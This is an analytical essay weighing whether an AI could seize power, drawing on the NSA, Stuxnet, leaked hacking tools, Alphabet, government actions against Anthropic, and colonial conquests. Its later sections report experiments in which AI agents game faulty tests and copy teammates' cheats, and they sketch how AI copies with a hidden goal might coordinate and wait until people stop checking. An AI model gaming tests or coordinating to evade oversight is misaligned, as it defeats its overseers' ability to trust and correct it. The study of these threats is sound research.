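Only eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for everyone below level 4. Criminals can attempt the others, but are less likely to succeed. In the 2026 study, experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless staff, because these attacks rely on the defender's mistakes. Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that an AI needs the NSA's abilities to break into anything valuable, and AI agents already carry out some of these simpler attacks. The premise is more plausible for well-defended targets such as military networks, but even there the scores are rough. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels, and RAND warns that states keep most of their best attacks secret, so the scores may be too low.

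### Stuxnet

The best-known operation of the top kind is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, with the NSA doing much of the American work, though neither government has admitted this. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas fast to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need.

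The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry Stuxnet in on a removable drive, perhaps without knowing it. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggest that the attackers first infected the personal computers of people who worked at the plant. Once inside, the program attacked only if it found a particular Siemens controller and enough frequency converters (devices that set a motor's speed) from one Finnish and one Iranian manufacturer. International inspectors didn't know which converters Natanz used, so if Natanz was the target, the attackers knew the plant better than the inspectors did.

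The attack that researchers understand best ran in a cycle:

1. Stuxnet switched off the warnings and sped up the centrifuges for 15 minutes, towards 1,410 rotations per second. The normal speed was 1,064.
2. It waited 27 days.
3. It slowed the centrifuges for 50 minutes, towards 2 rotations per second, and then returned them to normal speed.
4. It waited another 27 days and started again.

At 1,410 rotations per second, the wall of the centrifuge moves at 443 metres per second, about as fast as its aluminium can stand. But the converters gained only 0.3525 rotations per second each second:

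0.3525 × 900 seconds ≈ 317

1,064 + 317 = 1,381

The attack would therefore have ended just before the centrifuges reached the speed certain to destroy them. They might have broken anyway, because a centrifuge can shake itself apart at lower speeds. Albright and colleagues concluded that the attackers failed if they wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if they wanted to break a limited number without anyone noticing.

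Stuxnet took years to prepare. An earlier version, which closed valves instead of changing centrifuge speeds, was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Iran removed about 1,000 broken centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Stuxnet was probably the cause, but this is not certain because about 10% of Iran's centrifuges failed every year anyway.

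Iran recovered quickly. Its output of enriched uranium rose during the same months, although it might have risen further without the attack. The institute's follow-up report in 2011, which Dawn quoted, found that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but didn't delay the build-up of enriched uranium. The loss may still have mattered, because Iran's materials were limited. Iran Times, covering the same report, cited an estimate that Iran had enough for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. It had installed 9,000 and lost 1,000 to ordinary breakage, so Stuxnet would have used up between a fifth and a half of what remained. American officials privately estimated that the whole nuclear programme was delayed by 18 months to two years. By late 2013, however, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025.

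### Turning code into physical effect

*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, argues that cyberattacks slightly increase the power that strong states already have over weak ones. Many commentators drew the opposite lesson from Stuxnet, that hackers could now cripple powerful states. Lindsay reasons that code is difficult to turn into a weapon, which makes attack harder and defence easier than people assume. Stuxnet's attackers had to learn how one plant worked, get code into it, make the code fit particular machines and keep the result hidden. They also had to test it, and Israel reportedly did so on real centrifuges of the Iranian type.

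In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lindsay defended this view against his co-author Lucas Kello, a scholar who thought that cyber weapons required a new theory of conflict. Lindsay cites a report that President George W. Bush's administration approved $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum fits RAND's top level, and it leaves out everything the NSA, the CIA and Israel's Mossad had built up beforehand. Yet the defenders had carelessly used default passwords and left publicly known flaws unfixed. Once outsiders discovered Stuxnet, security experts around the world analysed it and supplied fixes that cost Iran nothing.

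Lindsay also thinks secrecy limited what the attackers could attempt. Destroying the whole plant at once would have revealed the sabotage, so they settled for gradual damage. The need for secrecy also makes such weapons poor for threats, because a state that describes the flaw it plans to use lets its enemy fix it. A surprise attack on computers can help an invader, but only if soldiers or aircraft follow before the victim recovers. Lindsay adds that spying is one input among many and "not a decisive advantage".

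Kello's main concern was harm short of war, and later events partly support it. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. Workers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand, which is also consistent with Lindsay's view. Lindsay's argument matters more for a takeover, since an AI would need lasting control, not just the ability to cause damage.

Some obstacles would be lower for an AI. Its copies could study manuals and write code for thousands of different plants at once, whereas Stuxnet's makers concentrated on one, but they would still need equipment to test the code on. *Age of Deception* (Lindsay, 2025) argues that the success of spying and sabotage depends less on advanced technology than on political context, and that trust in digital systems creates the openings. An AI that companies had installed in their control rooms would have the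 trust that Stuxnet's makers lacked, and it would not need anyone to carry in a drive.

### What bulk telephone records added

For more than a decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the US government, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also knew of no terrorist plot that the programme had uncovered.

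The programme came closest to a success in the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. The board thought the FBI might well have found Moalin without the programme. The records mostly duplicated information that investigators already had or could get with ordinary legal requests.

Part of the difficulty is that terrorists are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 300 million are plotting attacks, and that a search of the records picks out 99% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The search would flag 990 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so only about one in 300 of those flagged would be a plotter. The agency couldn't investigate all of them, but a million AI copies could at least read everything available on each one. The board measured what human analysts got from the records, which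 may be less than an AI could get.

In a July 2014 report, the board judged one interception programme valuable. The programme targets particular foreigners abroad and collects the content of their messages. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from it. The agency seems to have gained more from choosing its targets well than from collecting records on everyone.

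### The stolen tools

The NSA has also failed to keep its own hacking tools secret. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing them, and nobody has shown publicly who was in the group or how it got the tools. On 14 April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The agency had reportedly used it for more than five years. It had warned Microsoft before the release, and Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

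Four weeks later, on 12 May, EternalBlue was spreading WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, halted the outbreak by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran.

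NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread using EternalBlue and stolen passwords. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, close to the NSA's budget for 2013. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days.

These attacks weaken premise 1. The attackers used a tool from the world's strongest hacking agency without matching its staff, budget or years of research, because software costs almost nothing to copy. An AI could steal tools in the same way. But neither attack gave anyone much power. WannaCry's makers collected only about $140,000 in ransom, and NotPetya did not make Ukraine submit to Russia. The victims rebuilt their systems and installed the fix, after which the tool was much less useful.

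### Why the agency does not rule the world

As far as anyone knows, the NSA has never tried to take over the world, so its record on things it did try is more useful. It had official approval to search telephone records for terrorists, but found almost none. It also tried to keep its tools secret, but some leaked. The attackers at Natanz deliberately held back, so the result understates what they could have done, but they did want to slow Iran's nuclear program and managed it only for a while.

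These failures suggest a real lack of ability, and sceptics can cite them. The agency can learn what a foreign minister says on the telephone, but it cannot make the minister obey. It depends on diplomats, soldiers and police for that, and they may fail too. The United States intercepted communications in Afghanistan for twenty years, controlled the air and had about 100,000 troops there at the peak, but the Taliban still retook the country in 2021.

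The agency also has reasons for restraint that an AI seeking power would not share. The NSA's leaders answer to the president, the courts and Congress, which ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015. Most of its staff presumably joined to protect their country and would refuse to help overthrow its government. An AI might have no such scruples and ignore the law. But it would then lack the agency's legal powers, such as court orders that force telephone companies to cooperate.

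A conspiracy inside the NSA would also have trouble staying secret. Even before Snowden's leak, the intelligence agencies planned to investigate about 4,000 employees and contractors with high-level clearances, according to Help Net Security's *Detailed US intelligence community's $52.6 billion budget leaked*. Snowden still managed to take the documents. AI copies that reliably shared one goal would not have this problem with insiders leaking secrets.

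Rival states are harder to classify. China and Russia have large spy agencies of their own, and hacking their networks would not remove their nuclear weapons. The United States holds back partly because it has cities to lose, whereas an AI may care only about its data centres. But the armies and defences of these rivals, and of the United States itself, would also stand in an AI's way.

The case therefore gives premise 2 moderate support. The best spying and hacking in the world, even with more than $10 billion a year in funding, are not enough to gain control, so an AI with only those abilities would probably fail. It would also need force, allies who had force, or control over something people could not do without. The NSA's record can't show how hard these would be to get.

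### Turchin's proposal

Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* names the NSA and the Chinese government as the two most likely places for narrow AI to produce a decisive strategic advantage. A secret agency could learn from everything outside researchers publish without sharing its own discoveries. The NSA also belongs to a state with nuclear weapons, vast stores of data and other secret programmes, so the same AI would be worth more to it than to a company.

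Turchin's most plausible route is "informational dominance", in which one side learns all its enemy's secrets while keeping its own. If an agency knew where every enemy missile was and how to disable it, its government could threaten a first strike that the enemy could not answer. The government might then force the enemy to accept inspections without a war.

A government would also have to know that it was ahead, or it might not dare to act. Turchin argues that spying solves this problem better than other weapons do. During the Second World War, the Allies read messages that Germany had encrypted with Enigma machines. They could infer that the Germans had no comparable success, because they never saw the Germans mention one or switch to much harder codes.

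The proposal fits the evidence about unused implants, because AI could read far more of what the agency collects. But the advantage would have to be almost complete, since a single missed nuclear submarine could destroy several cities, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. Turchin expects any such lead to last about a year at most. He does not recommend the plan, and warns that a government that misjudged its lead could start a world war.

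Turchin's assumption that a secret agency will always stay ahead of public research is also less plausible for AI than for cryptography. In the 1970s the NSA helped strengthen an American encryption standard against a method of attack that academics did not publish until around 1990. Today private companies build the strongest known AI models and own much of the hardware that runs them, so an agency that wanted such a lead would probably have to get it from those companies.

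## Alphabet and the power of a very large company

Alphabet is a better test than the NSA of what money, engineers and computers can achieve on their own, because the NSA is part of a state and can call on its laws and armed forces. Alphabet has no such backing, but it is much richer.

### Staff, money and computing power

Alphabet (2026) reported 194,668 employees in March 2026, nearly five times the NSA's estimated staff in 2013. Its revenue from July to September was $127.58 billion, up 25% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's AI app, Gemini, had reached a billion users.

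Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in those three months, mostly on data centres, servers and chips. That's slightly more than the US government requested for a whole year of military intelligence, and about three times the NSA's likely annual budget. Alphabet spent 21% more on this than its businesses brought in as cash, so it borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. The company ended September with just over $1 trillion in assets.

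Alphabet doesn't publish its total computing power, but in July Alphabet (2026) said that its Gemini models were processing 22 billion tokens per minute for software developers and other businesses that pay to use them. If each copy handled 103 tokens per second, the speed of Claude Fable 5.2, the work would take about 3.6 million copies running at once. The real number is probably lower, because the total seems to include text the models read as well as write. But the total leaves out the models' use in Google's own products, such as search.

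Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's latest filing, some stretching past 2031. Most of the long-term commitments the company listed in June were for future supplies of hardware. An AI that controlled Alphabet's bank accounts would still have to wait for manufacturers to deliver that hardware.

### Courts, fines and national bans

In October 2020 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google for illegally protecting its monopoly in search. Google had been paying Apple and other companies billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on their devices. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024. The government then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

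The final judgment, from December 2025, restricts how Google distributes its services. Google must also share some search data with competitors and provide them with search results, according to Alphabet's second-quarter filing (Alphabet, 2026). Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend some of the remedies. The court denied the request as premature. The government filed its own appeal in February.

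Google can't ignore the judge, but courts take a long time to overrule a company of its size. Google kept its business intact for more than five years after the government sued, and its search revenue was still growing by 12% a year in the third quarter of 2026.

Fines hurt Google less than orders to change its business. In July 2026 the European Court of Justice rejected Google's last appeal against a fine that the European Commission had imposed eight years earlier over Android, its phone software. Google paid $5.2 billion including interest. At the end of June Alphabet had set aside $17.4 billion for fines and settlements, which is less than two weeks' revenue. After the games company Epic won a jury trial over Google's app store, a judge ordered Google to change how the store works. Google lost its appeal and is now complying.

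Governments can also shut the company out of a country. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in China and sent Chinese users to its Hong Kong site. China now blocks Google's search engine, Gmail and YouTube. Russian authorities seized the bank account of Google's local subsidiary in 2022, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy.

These cases fit Paul Christiano's guess that a very rich firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal everyone else's. Alphabet's staff live in countries with police forces, its money is in banks that obey courts, and its data centres can't move. The East India Company did conquer territory, but it had its own army.

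Alphabet has never tried to defy a major government by force, so nobody knows how much damage it could do. It could do a lot of harm to almost any country within a day by switching off its search engine, email and cloud services. This threat would probably work only once, because the government would take over the data centres and customers would move to competitors.

### Two government actions against Anthropic

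The US government has also used its power directly against an AI developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order of the same month disclaims any licensing requirement.

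The search case took years, whereas this action took effect almost at once, which suggests that a state can move quickly when it believes its security is at risk. But withdrawing a model from customers is much easier than getting rid of it. Anthropic must have kept the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run), since it could bring the models back less than three weeks later. The action also depended on Anthropic obeying, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model were running somewhere its developer didn't control.

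In the other dispute, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

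Anthropic had won in California in August, when a federal court ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority of the appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army that relies on an AI gives some power over itself to anyone who can change how the AI behaves. A hostile AI could also have this power, without owning anything. The Pentagon case supports premise 4, since the state could punish the company, but it also suggests why a state might one day find it hard to stop using an AI.

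### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from companies, because they think a company is already a kind of superintelligence. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations nonhuman autonomous entities that pursue their missions without caring about people, yet have done a great deal of good. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), describes a corporation as an AI with people for components. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, and argues that the whole has preferences and a great deal of power to satisfy them. If companies are superintelligences, we have lived with superintelligences for centuries and they haven't taken over.

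The usual reply is that companies are superhuman only at work that people can divide among themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of Boeing, which can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could because thousands of people can each work on a part. But if a company as large as Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, the best it could have done was let its strongest player choose the moves. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are often worse at it than their own chief executives.

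AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, makes the same point with an example from physics. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to develop general relativity, which Einstein did largely alone. No company could write an operating system in a minute either, however many programmers it hired.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a simple model to show how slowly a group's best idea improves as the group grows. Suppose that each person suggests one idea, that the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that the group always picks the best one. The expected quality of the winning idea is then:

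| People in the group | Best idea, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 10 million | 206 |

(Miles quoted lower scores from his own simulation, which would fit a standard deviation of about 10.) Going from a thousand people to ten million adds only 41 points. Even this overstates what the group can do, because people with similar training tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. Miles's example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing AI, won against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, so a company of human Go players would have rejected it even if somebody had suggested it.

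Miles deliberately left out companies that use AI, but by 2026 that includes every large company. Alphabet is a particularly clear example because its subsidiary DeepMind built AlphaGo, so in one sense a company did play move 37. Once a firm has software that can both produce and judge ideas better than its staff can, its best people no longer limit how good its ideas can be.

Miles also thinks governments can control companies in large part because companies react slowly. In the search case, for example, both sides took years and neither could surprise the other.

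These replies are persuasive against the claim that AI must be safe because companies have been. They give less support to the fear of many human-level copies. If the copies are no cleverer than people, their best idea is limited in the same way as a company's, and adding copies improves it only slowly. The copies would still react much faster than any company.

### A company of copies

A company whose staff were all AI copies would escape some of these limits. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes one in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). In the opening, which Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes, Patel says that people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and overlook the advantages AIs have because they are digital. For example, developers can copy and merge them.

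Copying would change hiring most. Companies spend months finding good people and years training them, and the best ones are rare. Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers who all have the skills and judgment of Jeff Dean, one of its most admired programmers. *Bookmark*, a blog note on the essay, highlights the point that a firm could also copy an entire team that works well together.

Miles's model shows why this might matter more than the number of workers. If one worker's ideas average 150 instead of 100, the best idea from a thousand copies of that worker would score about 215, compared with 206 for the best idea from ten million average workers. This assumes that the copies' ideas vary as much as different people's do, which is doubtful because copies of one worker would often think of the same thing.

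Alphabet could afford to buy as many hours of AI work as its whole staff works in a year. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of about $36 an hour, they would cost about $14 billion, or 11% of one quarter's revenue. Current models can't do all of the staff's jobs, so buying these hours would not replace the whole staff.

Patel expects knowledge to spread faster as well. In a human company, managers hear a simplified version of what their staff know, and *The UFAI among us* complains that corporations pass information down well and up badly. Patel imagines copies of an AI chief executive working throughout the firm and returning what they learn to one central model. The central model could then test a thousand strategies in a few minutes, including how regulators would respond to a takeover of another company. (Even Patel's superhuman executive has to think about the regulators.)

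Today's models can't easily merge what they learn. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge from training, but what one copy learns on a job stays in its own working text unless it writes notes for the others or the developer retrains the model. Notes lose detail, just as reports to a manager do, and retraining takes time.

People might keep formal control of such a firm. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines that by the late 2030s many companies have a human board, some human workers and almost no human managers. The board could still dismiss the AI, but it would probably depend on the AI to understand the business.

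Shared goals would be the company's largest advantage, if the copies had them, because it could then save much of what it now spends on supervision. The copies would have to work together for their owner in Patel's firm, but against everyone else in a takeover. Experiments could partly answer whether they would do either.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code around particular tests, and to stop and explain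 if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by making its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

In most of the experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it normally labelled cheating code "accepted". The following results come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

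| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling the agents that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the 68 single agents who saw that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but didn't see it.

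Vaid offers two explanations for the spread, and both are probably true. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same cheat less often when the label changed. A teammate's cheat also shows how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which would explain why many agents copied it even after a rejection.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without any labels. In each network, one agent cheated in every round and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

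Warnings helped if they came early. When honest agents in the networks warned the others about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, a warning in the chat left 20% of agents cheating if the cheat had no label, but 82% if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for all of Anthropic's models. Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

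### A shared habit and a shared plan

These results are evidence against a simple version of the claim that copies will have common goals. All the agents in the networks were copies of one model with the same instructions about cheating, but only some cheated, depending largely on what they had seen. A group of copies that starts out united could split in the same way once its members do different jobs.

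Copies may also share errors. If ten people each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw in a plan, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If ten copies always miss the same flaws, the chance is still 10%. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, since their answers vary from one attempt to the next. In Vaid's experiments, though, a shared blind spot wasn't the problem, because the model could recognise the cheat when its job was to look for it. As a reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers who saw those cheats, all running on the same model, went on to cheat.

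It is also unclear how long a habit of cheating lasts. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

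Carrying out a plan together is much harder than picking up a habit. Every agent in these experiments could pass its own test alone, and its teammates could read the code afterwards. To take over a company or a government, copies would have to divide up the work, wait for the right moment and hide their actions from people and from any copy that disagreed. Vaid didn't test any of this. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

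A takeover might not depend on contagion, however. If training gave a model a hidden goal, every copy would have that goal from the start, and no copy would need to persuade another. The copies might coordinate without sending messages, since each could guess what the others would do. That would work better for simple plans, such as waiting until people had stopped checking, than for plans that depended on information only some copies had.

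A company could make such a plan harder by mixing models from different developers. In Vaid's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always exploited a faulty test once it had seen an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same kind of faulty test. Such a report helps only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. Vaid cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents told their group about a cheat but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

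## The East India Company and the Spanish conquests

As part of his case against an AI takeover, Alexander Kruel imagines in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* sending a hundred leading scientists and military strategists back in time to destroy the Roman empire. The visitors represent the resources an AI starts with, and Rome represents our society. Kruel gives each visitor a machine gun, which represents the AI's supercomputer. He expects the Romans to adapt and the visitors to run out of ammunition. Even if the visitors knew exactly how to make more, they would have no factories to make it in.

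When Kruel raised the example on LessWrong, another commenter replied that he had picked the wrong hundred people. The commenter would send diplomats to bribe important Romans, healers and architects to impress the rest, managers to organise production, and someone charismatic to found a religion. The hundred would stay off the battlefield and win over Rome's allies and leaders, so that Romans did most of the work. Kruel answered that this only swapped one kind of magic for another, because an AI that nobody had designed to manipulate people would have nowhere to get the skill from. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2011, because large language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it by people trying to persuade each other.

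Nobody can run Kruel's experiment, but small groups have conquered much larger societies. We can use these conquests to test premise 1, that an AI would have to match the strongest institutions before it could take over.

### The Company's first war

London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade in Asian spices. It soon turned to India, where it kept warehouses and a few small forts on the coast. Its directors disliked war because it cost money. In 1655 the garrison of Madras, one of its main bases, was down to 25 European soldiers.

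The Company first tried force in the 1680s, and History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company* describes its defeat. Josiah Child, the financier who ran the Company, wanted a fortified port in the rich province of Bengal and an end to customs duties there. He sent ten ships and six companies of infantry against the Mughal empire, which ruled nearly all of India. Three ships never arrived. None of the officers ranked above lieutenant, so merchants took command. The Mughal governor's army chased the expedition onto an island, where most of the remaining men died of fever. A Mughal fleet also besieged the Company at Bombay. According to Historic UK's *Josiah Child's War*, the Company apologised, paid a fine of 150,000 rupees and promised to behave better.

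Seventy years later the Company won in the same province. Its soldiers now had bayonets and light field guns, which Child's soldiers had needed to stop cavalry but lacked. The Mughal empire had also begun to break up after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, and its provinces had become rival states that needed money and allies. Because both the weapons and the politics had changed, the comparison can't show which mattered more, but it suggests that an outsider's chances depend heavily on whether the people it attacks are united.

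### From Plassey to 1858

In 1756 Siraj-ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a clerk turned soldier, helped retake it the next year. The Company then decided to replace the nawab and found partners at his court. The Jagat Seths, a powerful banking family, feared that Siraj would seize their wealth. They and Clive secretly offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's army commanders.

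The two armies met near Plassey on 23 June 1757. The National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey* puts Siraj's army at about 50,000 men with 50 field guns. Clive had about 3,000 men, of whom 2,100 were Indian, and a dozen guns. When heavy rain fell, Clive's gunners covered their ammunition with tarpaulins and Siraj's didn't. Siraj's troops assumed the British guns were useless as well, advanced, and ran into heavy fire. Mir Jafar, who commanded the cavalry, refused to join in. Clive lost 22 men killed and 50 wounded.

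Mir Jafar's treachery cost the Company very little, because his reward was a throne that belonged to someone else. The Company even made a profit on the bribe, since he had promised to give it £500,000 in return, according to The Past's *A victory of significance*.

Each gain then helped to pay for the next:

1. After Plassey, Mir Jafar became nawab but was little more than a puppet. He signed treaties that gave the Company money and growing control over Bengal.
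2. In 1764 about 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 at Buxar, as the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* reports. This time the Company won mainly by fighting.
3. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes and customs duties. It could now buy Indian goods for export with Indian taxes, and use the rest to pay soldiers.
4. The soldiers conquered more territory, which paid more taxes. By the mid-1850s the Company governed two thirds of the subcontinent.

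*Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Tirthankar Roy, 2010) estimated how much revenue the Company and its rivals collected. Its figures include the Peshwa, the leading ruler among the Marathas, who were the Company's strongest opponents.

| Yearly revenue, £ million | 1764 | 1800 | 1818 | 1853 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company territory | 3 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| The Peshwa | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | no longer ruling |
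| All Indian states together | unknown | 14–21 | unknown | 13 |

The Company's revenue grew sevenfold in 89 years, or only about 2% a year. That was enough because its rivals were getting weaker. Indian rulers often paid their commanders with land and the right to tax it, so each war left the ruler with less money for the next. The Company kept control of the taxes. In Bengal it let landlords own and sell their estates as long as they paid, and it sold the estates of those who didn't. Landlords who paid therefore had a reason to support the new government. Tirthankar Roy (2026), in *Constructing a colonial state*, finds that this settlement strengthened the flow of revenue and helped finance a centrally controlled army.

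The Company was also lucky to start in Bengal. In 1795 Bengal yielded about £52 per square mile, whereas Mysore, a southern state that fought the Company four times, yielded about £14 after its final defeat in 1799. But luck can't be the whole explanation, since the nawabs had held the same land and lost it.

Even Bengal's taxes didn't cover the cost of conquest. The army took 81% of the Company's revenue in 1796–97, and by 1809 the Company owed more than three times its yearly revenue. It raised 90% of its war finance in India, although loans cost only about half as much in England. Most of its soldiers were Indian too. Tirthankar Roy puts the standing army at 153,000 men in 1808, and the National Army Museum gives 250,000 for the early nineteenth century, perhaps because it counts more kinds of troops. Kaushik Roy (2011) argues in *The Hybrid Military Establishment of the East India Company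 in South Asia* that the Company won by combining British methods with Indian manpower, animals and money.

The East India Company's rise in India is strong evidence against the simplest version of premise 1. The Company collected roughly a third of all state revenue in India in 1800, and far less in 1757. It never had to be stronger than all the Indian states combined, because they never all fought it at once.

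Although the Company came to rule most of India, it could no more defy the British government than Alphabet can defy the US government today. In 1773, when the Company was close to bankruptcy, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate how it governed. In 1784 a new government board took charge of its political decisions. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and local rulers and thousands of civilians joined them. Britain defeated the rebellion and in 1858 transferred the Company's powers to the Crown.

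### Cajamarca and Tenochtitlan

The Company took a century to conquer most of India. The Spanish conquered the Inca and Aztec empires much faster. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses these conquests to argue that an AI might not need an overwhelming advantage to take over.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. A few years earlier an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the emperor, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca. He had about 40,000 men nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, and felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards ambushed his attendants and took him hostage, and his army held back, possibly to protect his life. Pizarro collected an enormous ransom in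 gold, then executed him anyway. Local groups that the civil war had turned against Atahualpa's side helped the Spaniards take Cuzco, the capital, in 1533.

The Spanish ruled at first through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. He escaped, raised an army and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake Cuzco. The last independent Inca territory held out until 1572.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000 people. The emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés in, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him for some months. When the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors.

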